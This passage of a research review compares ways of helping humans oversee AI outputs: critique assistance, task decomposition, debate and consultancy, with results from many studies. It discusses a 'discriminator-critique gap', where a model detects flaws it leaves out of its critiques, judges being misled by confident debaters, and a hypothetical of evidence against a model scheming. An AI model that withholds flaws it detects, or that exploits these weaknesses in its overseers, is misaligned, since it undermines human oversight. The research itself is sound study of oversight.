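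Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems both with and without GPT-4's help. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers would have found roughly 70% if they had kept those and searched for the rest as well as they did alone. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points but mostly stayed near the lines it had commented on. The extra problems in their reviews were largely minor. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

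The trial was small, so although its estimate of GPT-4's effect is almost exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half to about double the odds of finding a given problem. The critic was also weaker than CriticGPT in one respect, because it was ordinary ChatGPT with a one-line prompt. There may also have been less room for improvement, since these developers found half of the planted problems unaided, while Saunders and colleagues' workers found 27%.

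Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has written their own. Carro and colleagues used a similar order in their debate experiments, where judges chose a statement before reading any arguments. If a study comparing critique and debate showed critiques at the start but debates only after a first verdict, we could not separate the effect of the protocol from the effect of the timing.

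Later work has not removed the worry about anchoring. In a feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference submission and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four readers may have agreed more closely because the critique informed them or because it anchored them, and four ratings are too few to tell which.

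### What deployment changed

CriticGPT and the 2022 summary critic are several model generations old, and more recent code reviewers work differently. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT's approach suited simpler tasks and was not fit for deployment. Their reviewer at OpenAI found more critical problems with fewer false alarms because it could read the whole code base and run the code.

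They also deliberately gave up some real bugs to reduce false alarms, on the grounds that developers stop using a noisy tool. Their rule weighs the value of each comment:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug wastes an hour if nobody catches it, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment is then worth making only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be correct. The threshold would be lower with a more patient reader or a bug that wastes more time. During model training, where automated checks replace the human reader, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

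Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that developers find the comments useful, but it doesn't measure oversight, because there was no comparison group and a developer may change code that had nothing wrong with it. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Results elsewhere are mixed. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), developers in an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes acted on many automated comments, but some comments were wrong or irrelevant, and changes took longer on average to close.

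### Flaws a model detects but does not report

Critique assistance has a limit that better readers can't fix. A model might rate the hotel's program as probably wrong and still fail to mention same-day changeovers. Saunders and colleagues called the difference between what a model can detect and what it can put into a critique the discriminator-critique gap, and proposed a way to measure it:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
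2. It estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the experimenter keeps the one with the lower estimate.
3. Separately, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how serious each critique is, and the experimenter keeps the answer with the less serious one.
4. The gap is how much better the answers from step 2 are than those from step 3.

The gap was positive on summaries and did not shrink as models got larger. The larger models were better critics in absolute terms, but their critiques still seemed to leave out about as much of what they could detect. On artificial tasks, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle and negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. A negative gap is possible because step 3 includes an outside check on the critique, which step 2 lacks.

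A positive gap can arise even when the model has no specific flaw to report. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the writing style of someone who tends to produce poor summaries, which would be a good reason to doubt the summary.

McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to judge whether a contractor had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model's yes-or-no judgement is therefore a poor guide to the most a critique could reveal.

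More recent evidence suggests that the gap can nearly close on code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), model reviewers that had to give an explanation and a fix accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs. Other models judged that the explanations identified the planted bug in nearly every correct rejection. False alarms were a bigger problem, because the reviewers rejected 16% of the correct programs. If 10 out of 100 programs had a bug, a person reading the rejections would see about 10 real bugs and 14 false alarms. The study did not test whether people judge programs better with these explanations.

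### From flaws found to verdicts

The number of flaws people find can't be compared directly with the judge accuracy reported for debate, because accuracy also depends on how often judges reject sound work. Suppose half the summaries in a set have a planted flaw, and an unaided judge rejects 27% of the flawed summaries and 5% of the sound ones. The judge's accuracy is then 61%. If critiques raise the rejection rate for flawed summaries to 45% and leave the rate for sound ones at 5%, accuracy rises to 70%. If critiques also raise the rate for sound summaries to 23%, accuracy stays at 61%. The main experiments on summaries and on CriticGPT are compatible with either outcome, because neither measured how often people rejected sound work.

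Both teams tried to measure verdicts and reported the results in their appendices. Saunders and colleagues first asked people to choose the better of two answers, and treated the combined judgement of five unaided people as correct. Critiques written by people produced a significant improvement, while those written by the model produced a small one that could have been due to chance. The team dropped this design because it needed far more labelling, and turned to flaw-finding partly because they expected it to show an effect most easily.

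McAleese and colleagues tested model critiques on pairs of solutions to hard programming-competition problems, where one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw critiques of both solutions and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critiques did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, while the critic had only one attempt at each solution. The critic was also an early version that lacked the search method behind the main results.

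This was the CriticGPT experiment most like a debate trial, since people chose between two rival answers, one of which was known to be correct. It is little evidence about current critics, but it shows that a critic can be good at finding bugs and still fail to help people choose between two programs. McAleese and colleagues write that one step of critique may be substantially weaker than debate or consultancy, which can explain a problem over several steps. Neither they nor Saunders and colleagues tested debate or consultancy, so we can't tell from their data whether a reply from the other side would have helped.

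### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, scored whether people got the answer right, which makes their results easier to compare with debate. They proposed that it is easier to judge a critique than to write one, and that this continues to hold at higher levels. They tested the idea on 32 people with bachelor's degrees, using 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five Chinese exams or exam sections. The procedure had up to four stages:

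- **Answer:** a person answers the question alone.
- **Critique:** a person reads two such answers, assesses them and gives an answer of their own.
- **Critique of critiques:** a person reads the two answers and two critiques of them, and again gives their own answer.
- **Third level:** a person reads all of that plus two critiques of critiques, and answers.

Later stages have an unfair advantage because they build on more work. A critique of critiques takes five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took about the same effort, among people who had either answered alone or written critiques.

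| Exam | One answer | One critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of answers | Vote of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 (English) | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| GAOKAO Math | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| GAOKAO Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| KAOGONG (civil service) | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

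Critiques of critiques beat single critiques on every exam, by 1.6 to 8.1 points, but most of that advantage disappears when they are compared with votes. The gain over a vote of critiques is 4 points on GAOKAO Math, almost nothing on CET-6 and zero on GAOKAO Chinese. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so even the gain in mathematics is fewer than three questions. Critiques of critiques never did worse than a matched vote, which is mildly encouraging, but much of the improvement comes from having more people think about each question.

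It also took a lot of human labour. The average times for the five pieces of work add up to between 74 and 87 minutes per question. Wen and colleagues took two of the exams to the third level, where accuracy rose again, to 67.2% on CET-6 and 93.8% on GAOKAO Math, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best matched votes.

The results are less regular when people judge AI critiques. In these trials, Qwen2.5 models of two sizes wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person gave only the final judgement. The tasks were harder mathematics problems and questions from TEM4, an exam for students majoring in English. The models were more accurate on both than the participants working alone.

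| Human accuracy | Alone | After two AI answers | After AI critiques | After AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| TEM4, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| TEM4, 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

By far the largest improvement comes from reading two AI answers, before any AI critique appears. Critique assistance in the usual sense begins in the next column, where accuracy changes by +3.1, +1.6, +7.8 and −3.1 points. At the third level, accuracy falls in three of the four settings and rises by almost 8 points in the other. Judging by the percentages, each set probably had 64 questions again. If so, the falls amount to between one and three questions and could easily be chance. Even so, the results don't support the idea that each further level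 makes overseeing an AI easier. Wen and colleagues report no effort-matched votes for this part of the study.

People usually improved on the models' own judgement. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the human verdict was more accurate than the AI outputs from the stage before, and the average difference across all twelve was about four points.

However, the researchers removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. The questions it always got wrong are the most dangerous for oversight, because the judge would see two answers, and probably two critiques, that all make the same mistake. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to critique two wrong answers, it reached the correct answer only about 1% of the time, and it is unknown whether people would do much better.

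A person judging critiques of critiques sees two answers and two assessments of them, much like a judge after a short debate. The main difference is that the critics don't have to defend a side, and they may agree with each other or reject both answers. The questions are multiple-choice and the score is accuracy, so the same people could have judged debates or consultancies on them, but Wen and colleagues tested neither.

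## Human trials of task decomposition on its own

Task decomposition can split either the work or the checking. A model that rewrites the hotel's program as four short functions has split the work, but the judge still has to read all four. Reviewers split the checking when one looks only at the sorting and another only at the changeover rule, and the program itself doesn't change. Trials that split the checking usually score verdicts, as debate experiments do. The best-known trials that split the work scored the quality of the product or how quickly people could repair it.

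### Judging one step without seeing the rest

Ought (2020), a non-profit research lab, tested whether a group of people can evaluate an argument when nobody in the group sees more than one step of it. The experiment, which Ought described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used people in every role and no AI:

1. An expert reads a film review by Roger Ebert and writes a claim about it, either one that is almost certainly true or one that is almost certainly false (a probability of 90% or more in each case).
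2. The expert backs the claim with sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations from the review.
3. A second expert adds rebuttals, which may consist only of quotations.
4. Participants who have not seen the review each get one step. They estimate how likely a sub-claim is given the quotations, or how likely the main claim is if all the sub-claims are true.
5. At least four people judge each step, and a formula combines their estimates. The claim passes only if every step passes.

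Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, about half of which were false. Each claim came in three versions, and the fullest version averaged about four steps.

| What the participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Sub-claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

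Splitting the check probably contributed little to the 69%. People who saw only the claim had no evidence to judge it by, and their median estimate was 50%, so most of the improvement comes from seeing any evidence. A benefit from splitting would appear only as a difference between the last two rows, and Ought found no clear one, even though some participants in the last row had more text to read.

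Ought also chose the combining formula after seeing the data. The setting that gave 69% accuracy took roughly the lowest estimate for each step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%, which left the decision to the most sceptical participant. Accuracy was 59% with a more ordinary setting (the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%) and 55% with the median and a threshold of 75%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The results depend so much on the formula because participants' estimates for the same step varied widely. Participants also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average estimate above 50% even when the expert had written them to be false.

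Ought examined nine of these false positives from the more ordinary setting. In eight, participants had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The sub-claims therefore did not support the conclusion, and participants missed this even though they were asked about that connection in one step. The second expert could not point out the gap because no quotation from the review expresses it.

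A critic who could write their own sentence might have caught that error, so the trial probably understates what a split check could do. On the other hand, Ought's own staff wrote the claims and were instructed to pick ones that suited a small tree of sub-claims. Ought planned to continue with deeper trees and longer texts, but it is unclear whether it did. Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, announced the results on the forum LessWrong. The only comment on the post is from Wei Dai, who asked whether this was the final update because he could find nothing more recent.

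### Fact-checking in three parts

In the most informative recent trial, reported in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) recruited people online to judge ten factual claims, five of them true, and analysed the answers of the 233 who passed quality checks. GPT-3.5 had split each claim into three parts. For example, it turned a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services into these questions: whether the agreement is a treaty, whether its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and whether every member of the World Trade Organization has joined it. A smaller model checked each part against Wikipedia and combined the answers into advice, which was right for seven of the ten claims.

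Everyone first judged the claim using the same Wikipedia excerpts, then saw the AI's advice and gave a final verdict. One group judged the claim as a whole. Another did the same but at the end also saw the AI's answers on the claim's three parts. A third group judged every part before seeing the AI's advice and its answers on the parts, and a fourth did the same and also rated how useful each excerpt was. In the table, the figures for true and false claims are averages of the results for individual claims.

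| Group | All claims | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim | 71% | 75% | 66% |
| Judged the whole claim, saw the AI's parts | 67% | 69% | 65% |
| Judged each part | 66% | 63% | 69% |
| Judged each part and rated excerpts | 62% | 66% | 57% |

Judging each part lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%, a statistically significant drop. People became slightly better at rejecting false claims and much worse at accepting true ones. In theory, rejecting the whole whenever one part fails should shift errors in this direction, although these participants could combine the parts however they liked.

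Well over half of the overall drop comes from one true claim, about a Native American chief's service in the US Navy. The excerpts didn't have enough information to settle one of its three parts. About 80% of people accepted the claim when they judged it as a whole, but only 50% did after going through the parts. They may have rejected it because they couldn't confirm one part. That might be the right response in a safety review, but here it counts as an error because the claim is true.

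He et al. emphasise that judging the parts can help when the AI's advice is wrong. Among the three claims with wrong advice, it raised accuracy from 9% to 26% on one and from 59% to 63% on another, but lowered it from 33% to 15% on the third. Averaged over the three, both groups scored about 34%. The two claims where it helped were false claims that the AI had endorsed, while the third was a true claim that the AI had rejected. Splitting the check may therefore help mainly against false positives, but two claims are very little evidence, and about three quarters of the people who judged the parts still accepted one of them.

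The trial shows more clearly that people over-relied on the AI more when they only saw its answers on the parts than when they judged the parts themselves first. Over-reliance here means accepting the AI's advice more often than its accuracy warranted. On a measure of how often people kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong, those who only saw the AI's answers on the parts scored 0.47, compared with 0.65 for those who judged the parts first and 0.73 for those who saw no parts.

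These results come from favourable splits. He and colleagues started with 40 candidate claims, kept the 15 for which GPT-3.5's sub-claims were correct, and chose ten of those. A judge given the other splits would presumably have done worse. Current models are much better than GPT-3.5, and more reliable splits and advice could change the results in either direction.

Some evidence also suggests that people are too lenient when they judge something as a whole. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) re-examined human labels from four collections of summaries. A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if the source supports every sentence. They had five models score each sentence, then compared the human labels with the lowest score in each summary and with the average score. The average predicted the human labels better for all five models on two of the collections, and for three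 of the five on the other two.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou then looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. These made up between 2% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator reviewed a sample and confirmed 61 of the 78 sentences that all the models had flagged. People do seem to let mostly correct summaries pass, which is a good reason to check each sentence separately. But they did not test whether the original labellers would have judged the summaries better sentence by sentence, and He and colleagues' results suggest that the labellers might also have rejected more summaries that were fine.

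### Trials that split the work

The two most cited human trials of decomposition are older, and both used it mainly to improve a model's output. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book.

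People trained the model by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which at higher levels consisted of other summaries. This meant nobody had to read a whole book to give feedback. The books averaged over 100,000 words, and Wu and colleagues estimate that feedback would have cost more than 50 times as much per example without decomposition.

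The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5, but on average they were much worse than the human summaries and often read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, which is the more important result for oversight. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors adding up from level to level. A summary can match its input well and still misdescribe the book if the input was already wrong. An overseer who saw only the ratings for individual steps would therefore have judged the final summary too favourably. The trial can't show how often such an overseer would accept a bad summary, because a rating from 1 to 7 has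 no correct answer to compare it with.

*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested decomposition as a way to help people repair programs. This was a different team from the one behind the critiques of critiques. Thirty programmers, including eleven experts, of whom six were olympiad medallists, repaired GPT-4's failed solutions to 30 competition problems. They worked either from the original program or from a version that a model had divided into short functions, each with a description of its sub-task. The researchers checked that both versions gave the same outputs on test cases, to make sure the rewriting had not fixed the bugs.

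They measured how much a split helps with a quantity they call assistive value:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here Aₜ is the program after t minutes of repair, eval is the share of tests it passes, and T is the time limit. The score rewards both fixing the program and fixing it early. Suppose a program passes 20% of its tests until somebody finds the bug, and all of them afterwards. With a limit of 120 minutes, finding the bug after 30 minutes gives 0.2 × 30 + 1 × 90 = 96, while finding it after 90 minutes gives 48.

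To learn which decompositions help, the researchers had people repair several versions of the same program and explain what had helped or got in the way. They used five contrasting pairs as examples for a model that criticised, revised and ranked new decompositions. When people compared two decompositions without repairing the programs, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, so asking judges whether a decomposition looks helpful is a poor way to evaluate it. GPT-4 with the examples picked the more helpful one 78.1% of the time.

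With the best splits, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs, up from 30%, and experts 90%, up from 56.7%. The time non-experts needed to reach an average of 68% of tests passed fell from 40 minutes to 12. Nearly all of the benefit was on hard problems. Turning every loop and condition into its own function helped less, so the gain depended on where the model split the programs.

Participants in the trial by Wen, Zhong and colleagues debugged programs that had all already failed, so the trial did not test whether people would accept a wrong program or reject a correct one. It also did not test the subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which matter most for oversight.

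They did score verdicts when a weaker model did the judging. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GPT-4's programs rose from 6.1% to 22.4% on one set of problems. Both figures are far below the 50% that guessing would give, presumably because most of the programs were wrong and GPT-3.5 accepted nearly all of them. GPT-4 had solved about 18% of the problems in that set, so if the judging test used the same programs, a judge that rejected everything would have scored about 82%. The splits may have helped GPT-3.5 find errors, or they may just have made it more likely to reject any program.

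### Four scores and no debate

Only He and colleagues measured the accuracy of human judges, which is the usual score in debate experiments. Their participants had the AI's advice as well as the decomposition.

| Study | What it split | What it scored | Obstacle to comparing it with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | The check, among several people | Accuracy of a combining formula | Nobody gave a verdict on the whole argument |
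| Wu and colleagues | The work, and feedback on it | Quality from 1 to 7 | No correct answer |
| Wen, Zhong and colleagues | The work | Tests passed and repair time | Every program was wrong |
| He and colleagues | The check, for one person | Accuracy of the final verdict | The AI also gave its own verdict |

The 66% from He and colleagues doesn't show whether decomposition is better or worse than debate, which produced 84% with human experts in Michael and colleagues' trial. The questions, the judges and the material they saw were all different. No published study appears to compare decomposition with debate on the same questions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, similarly calls it premature to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision for AI agents in real use, partly because open-ended work often has no steps with checkable answers.

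Ought had most of what it needed to compare its method with something close to debate. Its trees already contained one expert's case and another's rebuttals, so a second group could have read each whole tree and given a single verdict, much as a debate judge does. Any difference between the groups' results would then have come from splitting the check. Ought describes this splitting as the main difference between its method and debate, but it did not test a group that read whole trees.

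### Parts that are still hard to judge

Even a well-designed trial on film reviews or encyclopedia facts would be open to the objection that its parts are unusually easy to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers using decomposition to decide whether a new AI model is safe. One part might be to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new model, and experts may disagree about that. Existing protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to every part. If that person misjudges the experiment's relevance, any safety assessment that relies on their answer may be wrong.

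The paper's reply is the condition mentioned earlier, that each part only has to be easier to judge than the whole. This is reasonable, but judging easier parts may not make the overall verdict more accurate. Suppose a judge is right about a whole claim 80% of the time and about each of its four parts 90% of the time, with independent errors. If the claim passes only when all four parts pass, the judge accepts a true claim 66% of the time and rejects a claim with one false part 93% of the time. On an even mix of these two kinds of claim, accuracy is about 79%, slightly worse than the 80% from judging the whole claim directly.

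Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out this trade-off more generally. In their model, a person with limited time and attention questions an AI's claim through a series of small checks. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail and leaves less effort for the other checks. They derive how much easier each check has to be to make up for this. In an example involving the multiplication of two tables of numbers, five small randomised checks meet the error targets, but a single full check with the same total effort does not. No people took part, so the difficulty of each check is assumed, and the example shows that splitting can help but not how often it does.

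Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm. Ought cared most about avoiding false positives and accepted that it would reject many true claims. That priority also makes sense for safety assessments, where approving a dangerous model is worse than delaying a safe one. It makes less sense for producing training labels in bulk, because a judge who rejects most good answers gives the model a poor training signal.

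*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) is about questions that no single expert can fully judge, but where each can rule something out. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but be sure that the problem isn't the heart. In the paper's method, a randomly chosen specialist says only whether the one option in their own field is correct. If there are K options and the model avoids the rejected option in a share q of the cases where a specialist rejects one, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q = 0.9, that is 70%. At that accuracy, it takes nearly four rejections to give as precise an estimate as one full answer. The method estimates a model's accuracy over many questions, but doesn't determine whether any particular answer is correct.

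### Errors between the parts

Another difficulty is that the whole can be wrong even when every part looks right. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance. Wu and colleagues' model was given only that passage and wrote that he wanted her hand in marriage. A person checking the summary against the passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also describe a resentment that builds through small details over a whole book. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the final summary misses the theme.

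Ought's trees had the same problem with context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it fairly clear that they were adults, and mentioned that one was a college graduate. But these clues were spread over the review, and a rebuttal was limited to about 200 characters.

Models now make few obvious mistakes when they split a text into its explicit claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 such claims, in which one misstated the original text, three more were missing, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding context. In *FineVerify* (2026), models split search questions into separate requirements and checked candidate answers against each one. Human reviewers found 59 of 60 splits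 fully faithful and agreed with 256 of the models' 266 verdicts on individual requirements.

Those tasks are close to ideal for decomposition because the question lists what a correct answer must satisfy. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) says that a bad split can lead to the wrong conclusion even when every verdict on the parts is correct. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) adds that wrong verdicts on the parts can also make the final verdict wrong. A checker sometimes has to revise its verdicts on the parts. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a run in which a model declared a proof step flawed, then withdrew the objection when it noticed that its counterexample did not match the exact statement. A procedure that collects each verdict once and combines them would have rejected the step.

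The hardest case is when every verdict is right and only the combination is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the hypothetical example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they fail together. A reviewer who sees one paper at a time can't notice this, and making each paper easier to judge doesn't help. The reviewers could add a question about shared assumptions, just as Ought included a step about whether the sub-claims support the conclusion, but this works only for assumptions that somebody thinks to ask about.

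## Model-judge experiments that set critique beside debate and consultancy

Experiments with model judges are cheap enough to show one judge the same answer under several protocols. In 2026 Ethan Elasky and Frank Nakasako of Palaestra Research, later joined by Naman Goyal, compared critique, debate and consultancy this way on programming problems and logic puzzles. In their February study, judges were mostly less accurate with debate than with consultancy. In their May study, debate beat consultancy by a wide margin for three of five judges, and a single critique did just as well as a full debate.

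### Debate loses in February

In the first study, *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, February 2026), GPT-5-mini argued before the weaker GPT-5-nano, and Qwen3-8B before Qwen3-4B. The programming tasks came from BigCodeBench+, the researchers' cleaned-up version of a set of Python problems with automatic tests. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, which requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of grids and applying it to a new grid.

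The models wrote their own answers and never had to defend an assigned one. There were seven formats: direct answering, plus one-proposer and two-proposer versions of debate, consultancy, and a format in which the judge saw only the solutions. Each proposer wrote a solution. In one-proposer debate, the proposer faced a critic. In two-proposer consultancy, the consultants did not reply to each other.

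When judging two solutions, the judge could call both right or both wrong. The researchers also ran each debate and consultancy with either the first speech a model wrote or the best of four. That gave 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy. Verdict accuracy was lower with debate in 11, tied in four and higher in one. Removing all the speeches left accuracy unchanged or improved it in nearly every condition.

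Debate did worst when both solutions were wrong. With the GPT-5 models on programming tasks, the judge was right about such pairs 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after a consultancy. The judge accepted 90% of all wrong solutions in that setting after debates, 39% after consultancies and 30% when it saw only the answers. Elasky and Nakasako attribute this to the judge watching two confident models answer each other's objections and concluding that one of them must be right.

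Two-proposer debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when it saw only the answers, while two-proposer consultancy changed 4.6%. But 76% of the changes after debate reduced accuracy. If the rest all improved it, debate lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points overall.

Debate won in only one setting, ARC-AGI with one GPT-5 proposer and the best of four speeches, where it scored 80.1% to consultancy's 75.0%. With first speeches, it trailed 72.6% to 78.0%. Better speeches therefore helped debate on these puzzles, and the researchers suggest that training the debaters might help too. But on the programming tasks with one proposer, picking the best speech slightly favoured consultancy.

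### One answer shown in four ways

In the May paper, Elasky and colleagues compared four formats, using one proposer throughout. The paper's names for the formats can be misleading, since "opening-only consultancy" contains no advocacy.

| Format | Name in the paper | What the judge sees besides the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | Opening-only consultancy | The proposed answer |
| Consultancy | Consultancy | The answer and the proposer's defence of it |
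| Critique | Opening-only debate | The answer, and the critic's verdict and reasons |
| Full debate | Debate | The answer, the critique and two rounds of speeches from both sides |

With few exceptions, the judge saw the same answer to a given question in all four formats, so any difference came from the added text. The critic could agree with the answer, unlike the second debater in Kenton and colleagues' open debates, who always opposed it. In each round of a full debate, the proposer and critic wrote at the same time, so each could respond only to what the other had written in earlier rounds.

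The paper covers 976 programming-competition problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In all five pairs, the debater could solve more of the tasks alone than the judge could.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves | Judge solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
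| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

The researchers had left mathematics out of the paper because a final answer reveals little about the reasoning behind it. In one pilot debate, the answer was right, but the critic had accepted the decisive step without checking it. In another, the proposer and critic agreed on a wrong answer to a problem about handing out candy. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics for the three open-weight pairs, still using problems with easily scored final answers.

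Their main score is macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores. For correct answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for incorrect answers applies the same calculation to the judge's rejections. A perfect judge scores 1 on both. A judge that accepts every answer scores 0 on the F1 for incorrect answers, however many of the proposer's answers are right.

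| Task and pair (debater / judge) | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
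| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate and critique score almost the same. The largest gap is 0.050, in favour of critique, and the average gap over the eight rows is close to zero. For the three pairs that gained from debate in the May paper, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. Critique also uses far fewer tokens. With the larger Qwen pair on code, it used about 31,000 per problem, compared with 60,000 for a full debate.

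In theory, this tie is expected because the tasks are shallow, and it is only weak evidence about deeper ones. It also doesn't show whether rebuttals are useful in training.

The choice of baseline matters more than the researchers' summary suggests. They count five of the eight rows as gains for debate because debate beat consultancy there. But on mathematics, consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer, lowered the judge's score by 0.07 to 0.11 compared with showing the judge the answer alone. With the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.750 with the answer alone, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate, so debate only undid the harm consultancy had caused. Compared with the answer alone, a critique raised the score by about 0.07 or more in four rows and changed it by at most about 0.02 in the other four.

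A defence helps in some places. On the puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash rejected a correct answer in 10.8% of all its verdicts when it saw the answer alone, and in 0.8% when it also saw a defence. But the share of verdicts in which it accepted a wrong answer rose from 13.3% to 18.3%. With a critique instead of a defence, it rejected no correct answers and accepted a wrong one in 9.2% of verdicts.

The gain from a critic doesn't seem to come merely from more text or computation. In a preliminary test on code, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant, which wrote and defended a separate answer. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair (+0.021, p = 0.24) and made the smaller pair worse (−0.056, p = 0.003).

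### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that critique improves on consultancy only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic writes.

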